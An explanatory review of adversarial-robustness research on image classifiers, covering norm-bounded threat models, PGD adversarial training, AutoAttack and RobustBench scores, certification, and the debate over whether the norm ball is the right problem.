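# Does solving norm-bounded adversarial perturbations lead to broader robustness?

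## Norm-bounded perturbations and how well models resist them today

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard example, the model is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It correctly labels a picture of a horse, but labels it a truck after an attacker changes the brightness of the pixels by amounts most people would not notice. Two research groups discovered this weakness independently around 2013. Battista Biggio and colleagues treated it as a security problem, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying deep image classifiers, coined the term "adversarial examples". Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, that such changes take little computation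 to find but rarely occur by chance.

Most research since then has studied one mathematical version of the problem, in which the attacker may alter an image in any way as long as the result stays within a fixed distance of the original. Thousands of papers address this version. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a classifier that withstood every such change would also do better against attackers who ignore the limit, or against fog, blur and other unplanned changes. Some critics think the restricted problem is too unrealistic to be worth solving.

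### What the attacker may do

Any claim that a model is robust depends on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In the version that researchers study most, the attacker wants any wrong answer and knows everything about the classifier, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). The attacker's change to the input is called a perturbation, and the threat model limits its size with a norm.

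A norm measures the size of a list of changes as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number in the list. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a grey image has three pixels, with brightness values of 100, 150 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. If an attacker turns it into 106, 142 and 203, the changes are +6, −8 and +3, so the L-infinity norm is 8 and the L2 norm is √(36 + 64 + 9), or about 10.4. If the attacker instead raises the first pixel by 10 and leaves the others alone, both norms are 10. An L-infinity limit of 8 therefore allows only the first perturbation, while an L2 limit of 10 allows only the second.

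The largest perturbation size allowed is called the budget, ε (epsilon), and all the images within that distance of the original make up the norm ball around it. Researchers usually rescale brightness from 0–255 to 0–1, so budgets are often written as fractions of 255. The standard dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number at once by up to 8 brightness levels. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, which amounts to about 2.3 levels per number if spread evenly, but an attacker could also use it all to move a single number across half the scale. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255.

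In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted these budgets from earlier work. The budgets were meant to exclude any change that would alter what the picture shows. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small norm-bounded perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

Given a norm and a budget ε, a classifier f is locally robust, or ε-robust, at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. The prediction can be wrong and still meet this definition, as when a network mislabels a horse as a truck and gives the same label to every x′ within the budget. Robust accuracy also requires the prediction to be correct. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. When the budget is zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, the ordinary score on unaltered inputs.

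### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to make its average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the answers get worse. Adversarial training places an attack inside that procedure. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it the form that has since become standard in 2017:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

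In the inner part of the formula, the attacker takes an image x with true label y and finds the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes the loss L. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that alternates a move with a correction:

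$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The three-pixel image shows what happens in one step. Let the budget be 8 brightness levels and the step size α be 2, and suppose that earlier steps have brought the perturbation to (+7, −3, +1), so that the network currently sees 107, 147 and 201. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which tells for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would make the network's answer worse. Say that the signs come out as plus, minus, minus. The attacker moves every pixel 2 levels in the direction indicated and gets (+9, −5, −1). The first change is now over budget. Projection returns the perturbation to the nearest point inside the ball, which for the L-infinity norm simply means cutting any change larger than 8 back to 8. The result is (+8, −5, −1),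 and the image becomes 108, 145 and 199. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at this new image and repeats. (In the L2 case projection works differently. If the perturbation as a whole is too long, the attacker shrinks all its entries by the same factor.)

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used these settings on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 per training image from a random starting point. Ten steps can cover 20/255, enough to cross the whole ball. They estimate that the extra gradient computations make each round of training take about nine times as much computing as an ordinary one.

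The search may miss the worst perturbation, so adversarial training may minimise a loss smaller than the true worst-case loss. Brau and colleagues conclude that this training can make a network much harder to fool without guaranteeing anything about any particular input.

### Attacks from above, proofs from below

Certification proves, for a given model and input, that no perturbation within some radius changes the answer. One method gives a solver the whole network as a system of constraints, but always settling whether such a perturbation exists is NP-complete for common network types, which in practice rules this out for networks of interesting size. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, lets the network vote on them, and converts the size of the majority into a radius that holds with high probability. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues concentrates on networks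 with a known Lipschitz constant, which is a cap on how fast the output scores can change as the input changes. If a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L2 norm gives "horse" a score of 3.0 and the runner-up 1.6, the gap of 1.4 divided by √2 yields a certified radius of about 0.99. Computing this radius takes only a single run of the network. However, it is difficult to build networks that have a small constant and still classify well, and no one has yet certified a transformer, the architecture behind some of the strongest image models, at radii comparable to those of older designs.

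Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. If a model is tested on 100 images and gets 30 wrong under attack, including any it already misclassified, its robust accuracy is at most 70%, because a better attack might succeed on some of the other 70. If a certification method proves that the model is both correct and stable on 45 of the images, its robust accuracy is at least 45%, because the proof may have failed on some of the other 55 only because the method is too cautious. Croce and colleagues chose to rank models by attacks because, they argued, the upper bounds are usually much closer to the true value. Nearly all the scores that researchers compare are therefore upper bounds, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

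### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For years this was a serious problem, because defenders chose the attacks used to test their own work. Many published defences only spoiled the gradient that the attack relied on, without making the network more stable. Some, for instance, rounded the input so coarsely that small changes in a pixel left the output unchanged. PGD then had no direction to follow, and its failure looked like robustness. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, would often succeed. But such attacks take skill and time, and results from different teams attacking different defences are not comparable.

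In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it still works where the gradient is useless. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Croce and Hein tested 49 published defences this way. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that all but one scored lower than originally reported; 13 lost more than ten percentage points, and eight lost more than thirty.

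RobustBench, a public leaderboard, grew out of that work. Its founders run AutoAttack on every submitted model themselves, at the fixed budgets given above. To be eligible, a model must have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same answer every time for the same input, and classify without solving an optimisation problem. Defences that break these rules tend to obstruct the standard attacks without adding much robustness, and no uniform test works well on them. The rules also exclude some legitimate ideas, such as randomized smoothing, but the founders accepted that bias so that people could trust the scores. AutoAttack flags its own results when they look unreliable, and the maintainers of RobustBench invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks and list the lowest known score for each model.

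That invitation is still needed. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes an add-on for robust classifiers that classifies inputs by their distance to a typical example of each class, where the examples shift with the network's first guess. Because that guess changes in jumps, ordinary gradient attacks fail on the add-on, and Wang warns that a naive evaluation would give a false sense of security. Wang therefore built an attack that creates perturbations using several stand-in models and applies them to the real one.

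### Scores in late 2026

The highest CIFAR-10 score on the leaderboard at the L-infinity budget of 8/255 is 75.28%, from a model with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. On a test set of 10,000 images, the model gets about 640 wrong without any attack, and AutoAttack finds a permitted change that fools it on roughly 1,800 more. Sajjad Amini and colleagues produced the model with the method in *MeanSparse* (2024), which flattens small fluctuations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. The network they started from has the same architecture and clean accuracy (93.68%) as the best one trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose score of 73.71% is the "74%" often cited as the state of the art in 2024. Amini and colleagues also ran a plain fifty-step PGD attack on their improved version, which scored 78.21%, about three points above its AutoAttack score, so the choice of attack matters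 even for a sound defence.

Progress has been slow. The leading entry in March 2021 had 66.56% robust accuracy, and the best in 2023 had 71.07%. When Niklas Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), reported a model outside the leaderboard with 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. That is close to the robustness record, with fewer mistakes on clean images. Much of the recent gain has come from synthetic training images. A smaller version of Wu and colleagues' model reached 56.9% accuracy against a forty-step PGD attack when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images came from a generative model. Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million training samples to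 get their result, and they expect robust accuracy at this perturbation budget to level off near 90% regardless of how much computing is used.

On ImageNet, the leaderboard's best model, also from Amini, has 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. The highest published robust accuracy appears to be 71.0%, reported by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* and measured under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images. The project's code repository (UCSC-VLAA, 2024) lists the model's clean accuracy as 83.9%. The model is a vision transformer with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To limit computation, the team did most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks, followed by a short final stage on larger images with stronger attacks. These scores are not directly comparable with those on CIFAR-10,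 because the ImageNet attacker has half the L-infinity budget.

These scores are from the best models, and the typical published defence does much worse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ("vanilla") models without such training. The table gives the results in per cent. It lists only clean accuracy for the ordinary models, since they were never meant to withstand an attack.

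| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Their mean robust accuracy | Most robust model: clean / robust | Best ordinary model: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 93.6 / 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 95.51 / 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 75.13 / 44.78 | 96.08 |
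| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 78.80 / 62.12 | 91.00 |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but they fall into 100 classes. A caption in *VanillaBench* gives the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models as 27 to 64%. That range cannot be right for the 98 models in the first row, because one of them reaches 75.28%.

Bunzel mainly examines how much clean accuracy is lost in making a model robust. Papers on new defences seldom report this loss, since they give the robust model's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model would have achieved. Compared with the best ordinary model, the average robust model's clean accuracy is 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity setting, 18 lower on ImageNet and 29 lower on CIFAR-100. This is the relevant loss for someone choosing a classifier to deploy, but it overstates the effect of adversarial training alone,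 because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and, in some cases, far more training data. Bunzel therefore also compared models with the same or closely related architectures, and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR figures are rough, because nobody has published ordinary scores for many of the larger networks and Bunzel had to use smaller related networks instead.

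The gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best ordinary model seems to shrink with scale. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity group, the smallest gap is 4.3 points, for a model that combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one. The transformer of Wu and colleagues, which is not among the 98, trails by 3.7 points. On ImageNet, the smallest gap on the leaderboard is 9.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the billion-parameter model of Wang and colleagues.

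## The case for the norm ball as a first step

The main argument for an L-infinity limit started from the way computers store pictures. A file that uses 8 bits for each brightness value loses any difference finer than 1/255 of the scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that a classifier should give two pictures the same label if no pixel differs by more than 1/255 of the scale. Their experiments allowed much larger changes. On MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, they let the attacker change every pixel by up to a quarter of the scale. They thought this fair because the pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits.

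An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the digits after a one-step gradient attack of this size. Giving attacked digits half the weight in training reduced the error to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size reduced it only to 86.2% at best. Adversarial training needs labels for pictures that nobody has labelled. The shortcut here was to copy the label of the original, so an altered 7 still counted as a 7.

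The norm ball is convenient because images inside a small enough ball can be assumed to keep the original image's label. People can't label every image an attacker might invent, but within the ball a computer can score a defence without their help. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, co-written with Goodfellow, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explained that the norm ball was originally intended as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would generalise to other problems.

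In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture to security researchers, Ian Goodfellow (2018), then a researcher at Google, compared norm balls to the fruit flies that geneticists breed because they are simple to work with. He thought norm balls were clear and difficult enough for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security, and warned that "the norm ball is not the real game". He also said it was a common misconception that the perturbations should be invisible. Ideally, he would have tested classifiers on every possible image. Since nobody can label them all, he wanted the perturbation budget to be as large as possible without changing the image's true class.

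This is also why he preferred the L-infinity norm to L2 for images. On MNIST without the 1s, the closest two digits from different classes, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart in the L2 norm. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved another 4 by 4.8, but it was still plainly a 4. An L2 ball wide enough to include that noise would also include changes from one digit to another. In the L-infinity norm, the noise measured only 0.3, while the closest pair from different classes was 0.76 apart.

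### Five claims

People mean at least five different things when they call the norm ball a first step, and each claim would take different evidence to refute.

The most modest argument for starting with the norm ball is that robustness inside it is necessary for broader robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, who between them had built and broken many defences, granted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that this threat model is "highly limited". Success in it does not imply success against realistic attackers, but they thought a model that fails in it would almost certainly fail against those attackers too. A counterexample would be a realistic setting in which a classifier is safe even though small pixel changes fool it.

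Goodfellow had hoped that a model trained to resist changes inside the ball would also resist changes outside it. Evidence that such models do no better than ordinary ones against attacks not used in training either would refute this. By 2018 he found the outcome disappointing. He had imagined that a simple method would solve the whole problem and do well inside the ball as a by-product. Instead, the best defences came from optimising the norm-ball score directly, and they did not generalise outside the ball. He expected more from indirect techniques such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident, because nobody designs them around a particular attack.

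Methods developed for the norm ball might transfer to other kinds of changes even if the trained models do not. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar et al., 2018) defines robust error for any set of allowed changes, of which the norm ball is one. The formula for adversarial training also works for any set. If a set of rotations replaces the ball, the attacker looks for the worst rotation. This argument would fail if the methods relied so heavily on features of the ball, such as how easily an attacker can follow a gradient and project back into it, that each new set of changes required new methods.

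Another argument for starting with the norm ball is that it helps researchers learn how to test defences. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence with no stated threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, whereas "at most 8/255 per pixel" gives everyone the same target. Work on that target produced several checks. An attack with more computing power should never do worse, and an attack with no limit on how much it can change the picture should always succeed, since the attacker can replace the picture with another one. Gilmer and colleagues add that a defence should never score better against a stronger attacker, such as one who can read the network's weights, than against a weaker one, since that would mean the test is faulty.

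Researchers learned these lessons slowly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents attacks on thirteen published defences. Most of the attacks required a new loss function that gradient descent could make progress on. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame the field's poor progress largely on weak evaluation, and want later work to start from similarly measurable sub-problems. If researchers repeated the same mistakes on every new problem, it would be hard to argue that they had learned much from the norm ball.

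The last claim is that failure on an easy problem predicts failure on harder ones. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models, arguing that a field unable to solve carefully limited problems has "little hope" with vaguer ones. Schmidt and colleagues proved something similar in a simple mathematical setting, where each class is a cloud of points in d dimensions. A single example can be enough to learn to separate the clouds with 1% error, but keeping the error at 1% under L-infinity perturbations of a fixed size requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of d, whatever the learning method. The same difficulty applies to more complicated data that can imitate the two clouds.

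If the harder problem includes every change in the ball, this prediction follows from the necessity claim. It makes a further claim only about problems that do not include the ball, such as attacks on text. For those problems, it is a guess about what researchers can achieve, and they would refute it by solving one of them before solving the norm ball.

### The necessity argument

The argument for necessity compares the norm ball B(x) around an image x with the set A(x) of all images that some real attacker could turn x into. Let y be the true class of x, and let c(x′) be the true class of an altered image x′.

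The argument has two premises:

1. The real attacker can make every change in the ball, so B(x) lies inside A(x).
2. No change in the ball alters the true class, so c(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).

It follows that

$$\Pr\big[\exists x'\in A(x): f(x')\neq c(x')\big]\;\ge\;\Pr\big[\exists x'\in B(x): f(x')\neq c(x')\big]\;=\;\Pr\big[\exists x'\in B(x): f(x')\neq y\big]$$

The left side is the share of images on which the real attacker can cause a mistake. The inequality follows from the first premise, because an attacker with more options can do everything that one with fewer can. The equality follows from the second premise, and the right side is 100% minus the robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of at most 75.28%. If both premises hold, an attacker who can make every change of up to 8/255, and perhaps others, can make that model misclassify at least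 24.72% of images.

The argument allows for attackers who make large changes, a common objection from critics, because A(x) can be arbitrarily large. The first premise is harder to defend when the attacker cannot make every change in the ball. Someone who puts tape on a road sign, for example, cannot brighten one chosen pixel by three levels. Carlini and colleagues mention malware detection, where attackers may not be able to set the classifier's input values directly as they can with pixels. The inequality also compares worst cases, and an attacker who cannot see the weights may never find the worst case. As for the second premise, researchers dispute whether the true class always stays the same inside the usual balls.

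Even if we grant both premises, the argument gives only a lower bound on the error against the wider set of attacks. Suppose an attacker can either make small pixel changes or rotate the image by up to 30 degrees, and we test two classifiers against this attacker on the same 100 images.

| Images on which the attacker succeeds | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| By small pixel changes | 5 | 25 |
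| By rotation | 60 | 12 |
| By at least one of the two | 63 | 30 |

The inequality holds for both, since 63 is more than 5 and 30 is more than 25. P fails far less often than Q inside the norm ball, but this attacker defeats P more than twice as often as Q. Eliminating all five of P's failures inside the ball would lower its total only from 63 to 60, because P also fails under rotation in two of those five cases.

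Necessity also doesn't imply that the norm ball has to come first. A model that resisted everything in A(x) would also resist everything in B(x), so researchers could work on the wider problem directly and solve the narrower one in the process. Starting with the ball has to be justified by one of the other claims, such as the claim that its methods are reusable.

Robustness within the norm ball also covers any natural perturbations that the ball contains. For example, if sensor noise never changes a pixel by more than the budget, a model that withstands the worst perturbation in the ball also withstands the noise. Carlini and colleagues give this as a reason to study worst cases even without an attacker. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an adversarial attack searches for it deliberately.

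### The defence by Mangal and colleagues

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give the fullest defence of the norm ball in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp is the family of norms that includes L2 and L-infinity). They admit that the research has had little clear effect on practice, since companies deploy models that adversarial examples can fool, and few use certified defences. But they regard resistance to norm-bounded changes as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters.

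Part of their case is that the norm ball is a useful diagnostic test, however real attackers behave. They imagine a classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, and tennis balls often appeared with dogs in its training data. Such a classifier relies on the wrong feature even when its answers are right. They argue that a small adversarial perturbation means nothing to a person, so if it changes the network's answer, the network must be relying on something equally irrelevant. They also doubt that larger models and datasets will fix the problem on their own, because adversarial examples are unlike anything that ordinary sampling would produce.

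They call norm robustness the "bedrock" of other kinds for two reasons. Researchers have adapted its methods to other changes, such as rotations, and some studies have found that models with better norm robustness also resist other changes better. Evidence that the methods can be reused does not establish that the robustness itself transfers, or vice versa.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that, although a classifier would ideally give the same answer for any two pictures that show the same thing, nobody can specify this similarity formally enough to prove anything about it. One could train a second network to judge whether two pictures show the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks, and a proof that relied on the second one would be worthless. This is a good reason to want a mathematical definition, but it does not show that pixel distance is the best one, and other definitions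 exist for some kinds of change.

### A rotation as a norm bound

Turning a picture by a few degrees moves every edge in it, and pixels along the edges may go from black to white. The result can lie far outside any usual norm ball even though the change is simple to describe, since it takes only one number, the angle. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, put the limit on that number instead of on the pixels. They describe the altered images with a function g:

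$$x' = g(x,\epsilon_1,\ldots,\epsilon_k),\qquad \text{size of the change}=\|(\epsilon_1,\ldots,\epsilon_k)\|_p$$

For a rotation, k is 1 and ε₁ is the angle, so a limit of 10 degrees gives a one-dimensional norm ball, the interval from −10 to +10. Brightness and contrast need two parameters, ε₁ and ε₂, which change a pixel of value v to (1 + ε₂)v + ε₁, clipped to between 0 and 1. With ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.1, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.93. The pixel changes by about 33 brightness levels, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but the L-infinity norm of the two parameters is 0.1. The ordinary norm ball is the special case with a separate parameter for every pixel value.

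To prove that no permitted angle changes the answer, Mohapatra and colleagues write g as a few extra layers and place them in front of the classifier. The combined network takes an angle as its input, and existing tools for norm-bounded inputs can analyse it. Testing many angles would not be enough. Even if an attacker tried a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees and the classifier survived at both 30 and 30.00009 degrees, some angle in between might still fool it. (Shifts by whole pixels are easier, because one can simply try them all.)

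On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, this method certified classifiers against changes about a hundred to a thousand times larger than the same tools could handle when the team first converted each change into a pixel-by-pixel limit. This is strong evidence that the methods are reusable, but no evidence that robustness to small pixel changes transfers to other kinds of change. Rotations needed a new proof, and a classifier certified against small pixel changes may still fail when someone tilts the picture. The approach also requires a formula for every kind of change, so it cannot cover changes that nobody has described.

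### Certification and the cycle of broken defences

Mangal and colleagues value certification highly because it could end the cycle in which one team publishes a defence and another breaks it. A certificate holds against every attack within the norm bound, including those not yet invented.

Mangal and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. The first, available before deployment, is verified robust accuracy, their term for the lower bound on robust accuracy that certificates give. Suppose that images of different classes always lie at least 2ε apart, and that the true class never changes within ε of an image. They prove that, under these assumptions, an attacker who can change each image by at most ε cannot push the model's expected accuracy below its verified robust accuracy. This holds because such a change to a correctly classified, certified image alters neither the model's answer nor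 the true one. A test set gives only an estimate of verified robust accuracy, but with 10,000 random images the estimate is unlikely to be more than one or two percentage points too high.

After deployment, the model can run the check on each new input and decline to answer when the check fails. If it answers, an attacker limited to ε cannot have changed the answer, because the original image lies within ε of the one received and must get the same label. Attackers can still make the system keep refusing by sending inputs that fail the check.

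Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that users may read too much into this. A certified answer can still be wrong: a classifier that labels every picture "horse" would earn a certificate on all of them. A certified input may also have been tampered with. If the check covers a radius of 0.5, an attacker could move a picture by 0.8, to a point where the network labels everything within 0.5 "truck", and the altered picture would pass. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that the attacker stays within 0.5, but certification ends the cycle only for attackers who stay within that limit. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to search more efficiently.

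Mangal and colleagues deny that robustness inherently reduces accuracy. If images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, as an earlier study found in standard datasets, some function classifies all of them correctly and robustly, and a simple Lipschitz check can certify its robustness everywhere. They concede that such a function may still be hard to learn and may require a much larger network than robustness alone would. They recommend building the certificate into training, because certifying a finished network can take up to five minutes per image, even for a small network. By their count, such methods had raised the best verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than half within a few years. Those comparisons used an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which is less than a third of the radius RobustBench allows for attacks.

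## The case that the norm ball is the wrong problem

A certificate protects a classifier only against attackers who stay within its limit, and critics doubt that real attackers have any reason to. Gilmer and colleagues made this case in the most detail. In 2018 they reviewed the literature on defences and found well over fifty papers that used the norm-ball rules and started from a random image in the data. Many of these papers were presented as contributions to security, but Gilmer and colleagues knew of none that had applied the rules to protecting a real system.

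### What an attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the inputs they are free to submit, from the most restricted to the least.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that a person cannot detect | Tiny changes to a stop sign (a common example, but a weak one) |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
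| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content or does a certain job | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever will unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

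The pirate has to show one particular fight, but a spammer can advertise with any words or pictures. Spammers often design an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. In the disguise example, a group of banned people want to get any one of them into a building. The guards don't know their faces but would stop anyone who covered up, so each disguise must look like a real face, though not the wearer's own.

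Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found none. A subtle change would often help the attacker, for example by letting an attack go on longer before anyone noticed. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change that works can try a more visible one, or start from a different image. They admit that a convincing example might still turn up, and they call their own scenarios rough sketches. Their argument doesn't address Goodfellow's original reason for the norm ball, which was that images inside it keep their labels, whether or not anyone can see the changes.

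### The stop sign and the boxing match

In the stop sign example, an attacker tries to make self-driving cars crash at a junction by altering the sign slightly so that the cars' classifiers misread it. Anyone who can reach the sign can also put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier, in any light and from any angle. The subtle attack takes expertise and may fail against a network the attacker has never seen.

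Road signs blow over in storms, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway, and even the best detectors miss some ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but misreads more unaltered signs.

Other popular examples have similar problems. A driver could perturb a licence plate so that a speed camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph and read the plate correctly. A clear spray that makes the plate overexposed in the photograph would defeat the reviewer too. Someone trying to impersonate an authorised person at a guarded entrance would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to glasses that fool only the computer.

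The boxing match example is more realistic. A pirate streams a pay-per-view fight to people who haven't paid, and an automated system shuts down any stream it matches to the original. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already use such tricks, and some have hidden films inside 360-degree videos.

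This pirate controls every pixel and can make any change inside the norm ball, so the necessity argument applies. But removing every weakness inside the ball would help the broadcaster little if cropping still worked.

### Norms and what people see

Even if some attackers need to go unnoticed, a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Suppose a 32-by-32-pixel picture has black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, and the pattern slides one pixel to the right. Every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. On a scale from 0 to 1, all 3,072 colour values (three per pixel) change by 1, so the L-infinity distance is 1 and the L2 distance is √3072, or about 55.4. No two pictures of this size can be further apart in either norm, yet a person sees the same stripes. Painting the whole picture mid-grey erases the stripes but changes each value by only 0.5, so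 both distances are half as large as for the one-pixel slide.

The problem is less extreme for photographs, but it remains. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples from CIFAR-10, a dog and a horse, that earlier researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. The altered pictures looked much the same as the originals but were at least 15.83 away from them in the L2 norm, more than thirty times the usual budget of 0.5.

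Sharif and colleagues then tested the reverse, whether pictures that are close in a norm look alike. They asked 399 people online to sort pictures into ten classes. One group saw the originals, another saw versions altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw versions at a similar distance from the originals that were meant to mislead people as well. The test included the L0 norm, which counts the changed pixels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

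| Norm and approximate distance | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4 to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| L-infinity, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91 | 79 | 36 |

For the L0 test, a member of the team edited digits by hand until they looked like other digits. For the CIFAR-10 tests, the team used gradient attacks that also changed the picture's structure. The L2 attack started from a picture with a very different structure from the original, and the L-infinity attack reduced the picture's similarity to the original after each step.

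The L2 distance in this study is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the L-infinity distance is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people, so their study doesn't refute the premise that the true class stays the same inside the balls used today. Smaller limits don't help with shifts and rotations, though, because a smaller ball excludes even more of the changes that people barely notice.

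Finding a better measure is difficult. Structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality, scored two pictures of different animals at 0.89 out of 1, but the horse and its rotated copy at only 0.36. Gilmer and colleagues add that some of the best measures of similarity in content use deep neural networks, whose robustness is itself in question.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, would drop the distance limit altogether. In this opinion piece, an altered image x′ counts as adversarial whenever its true class is still that of the original x and the model gets it wrong:

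$$c(x')=c(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\neq c(x')$$

This definition covers rotation, blur and lighting changes as well as small perturbations. Borji would plot a model's accuracy against the size of the change and judge the whole curve, including changes that people can easily see. Nobody watches most of the inputs to a system that checks millions of faces, which undercuts the usual reason for ignoring visible changes, that somebody would notice and report them.

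Borji wants to make the problem harder because he thinks the norm ball has kept researchers working on networks that rely too much on texture and too little on shape, and that a wider test would force them to look for different designs. But that test requires knowing the true class of every altered image, which researchers can't determine automatically outside the norm ball.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called for more research on visible attacks and on attacks the defender has not anticipated, since real attackers need not keep their changes small or reveal their methods beforehand.

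### The test set attack

The simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues consider, the test set attack, involves no perturbation. The attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. This works against any model with less than perfect clean accuracy, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes it easier.

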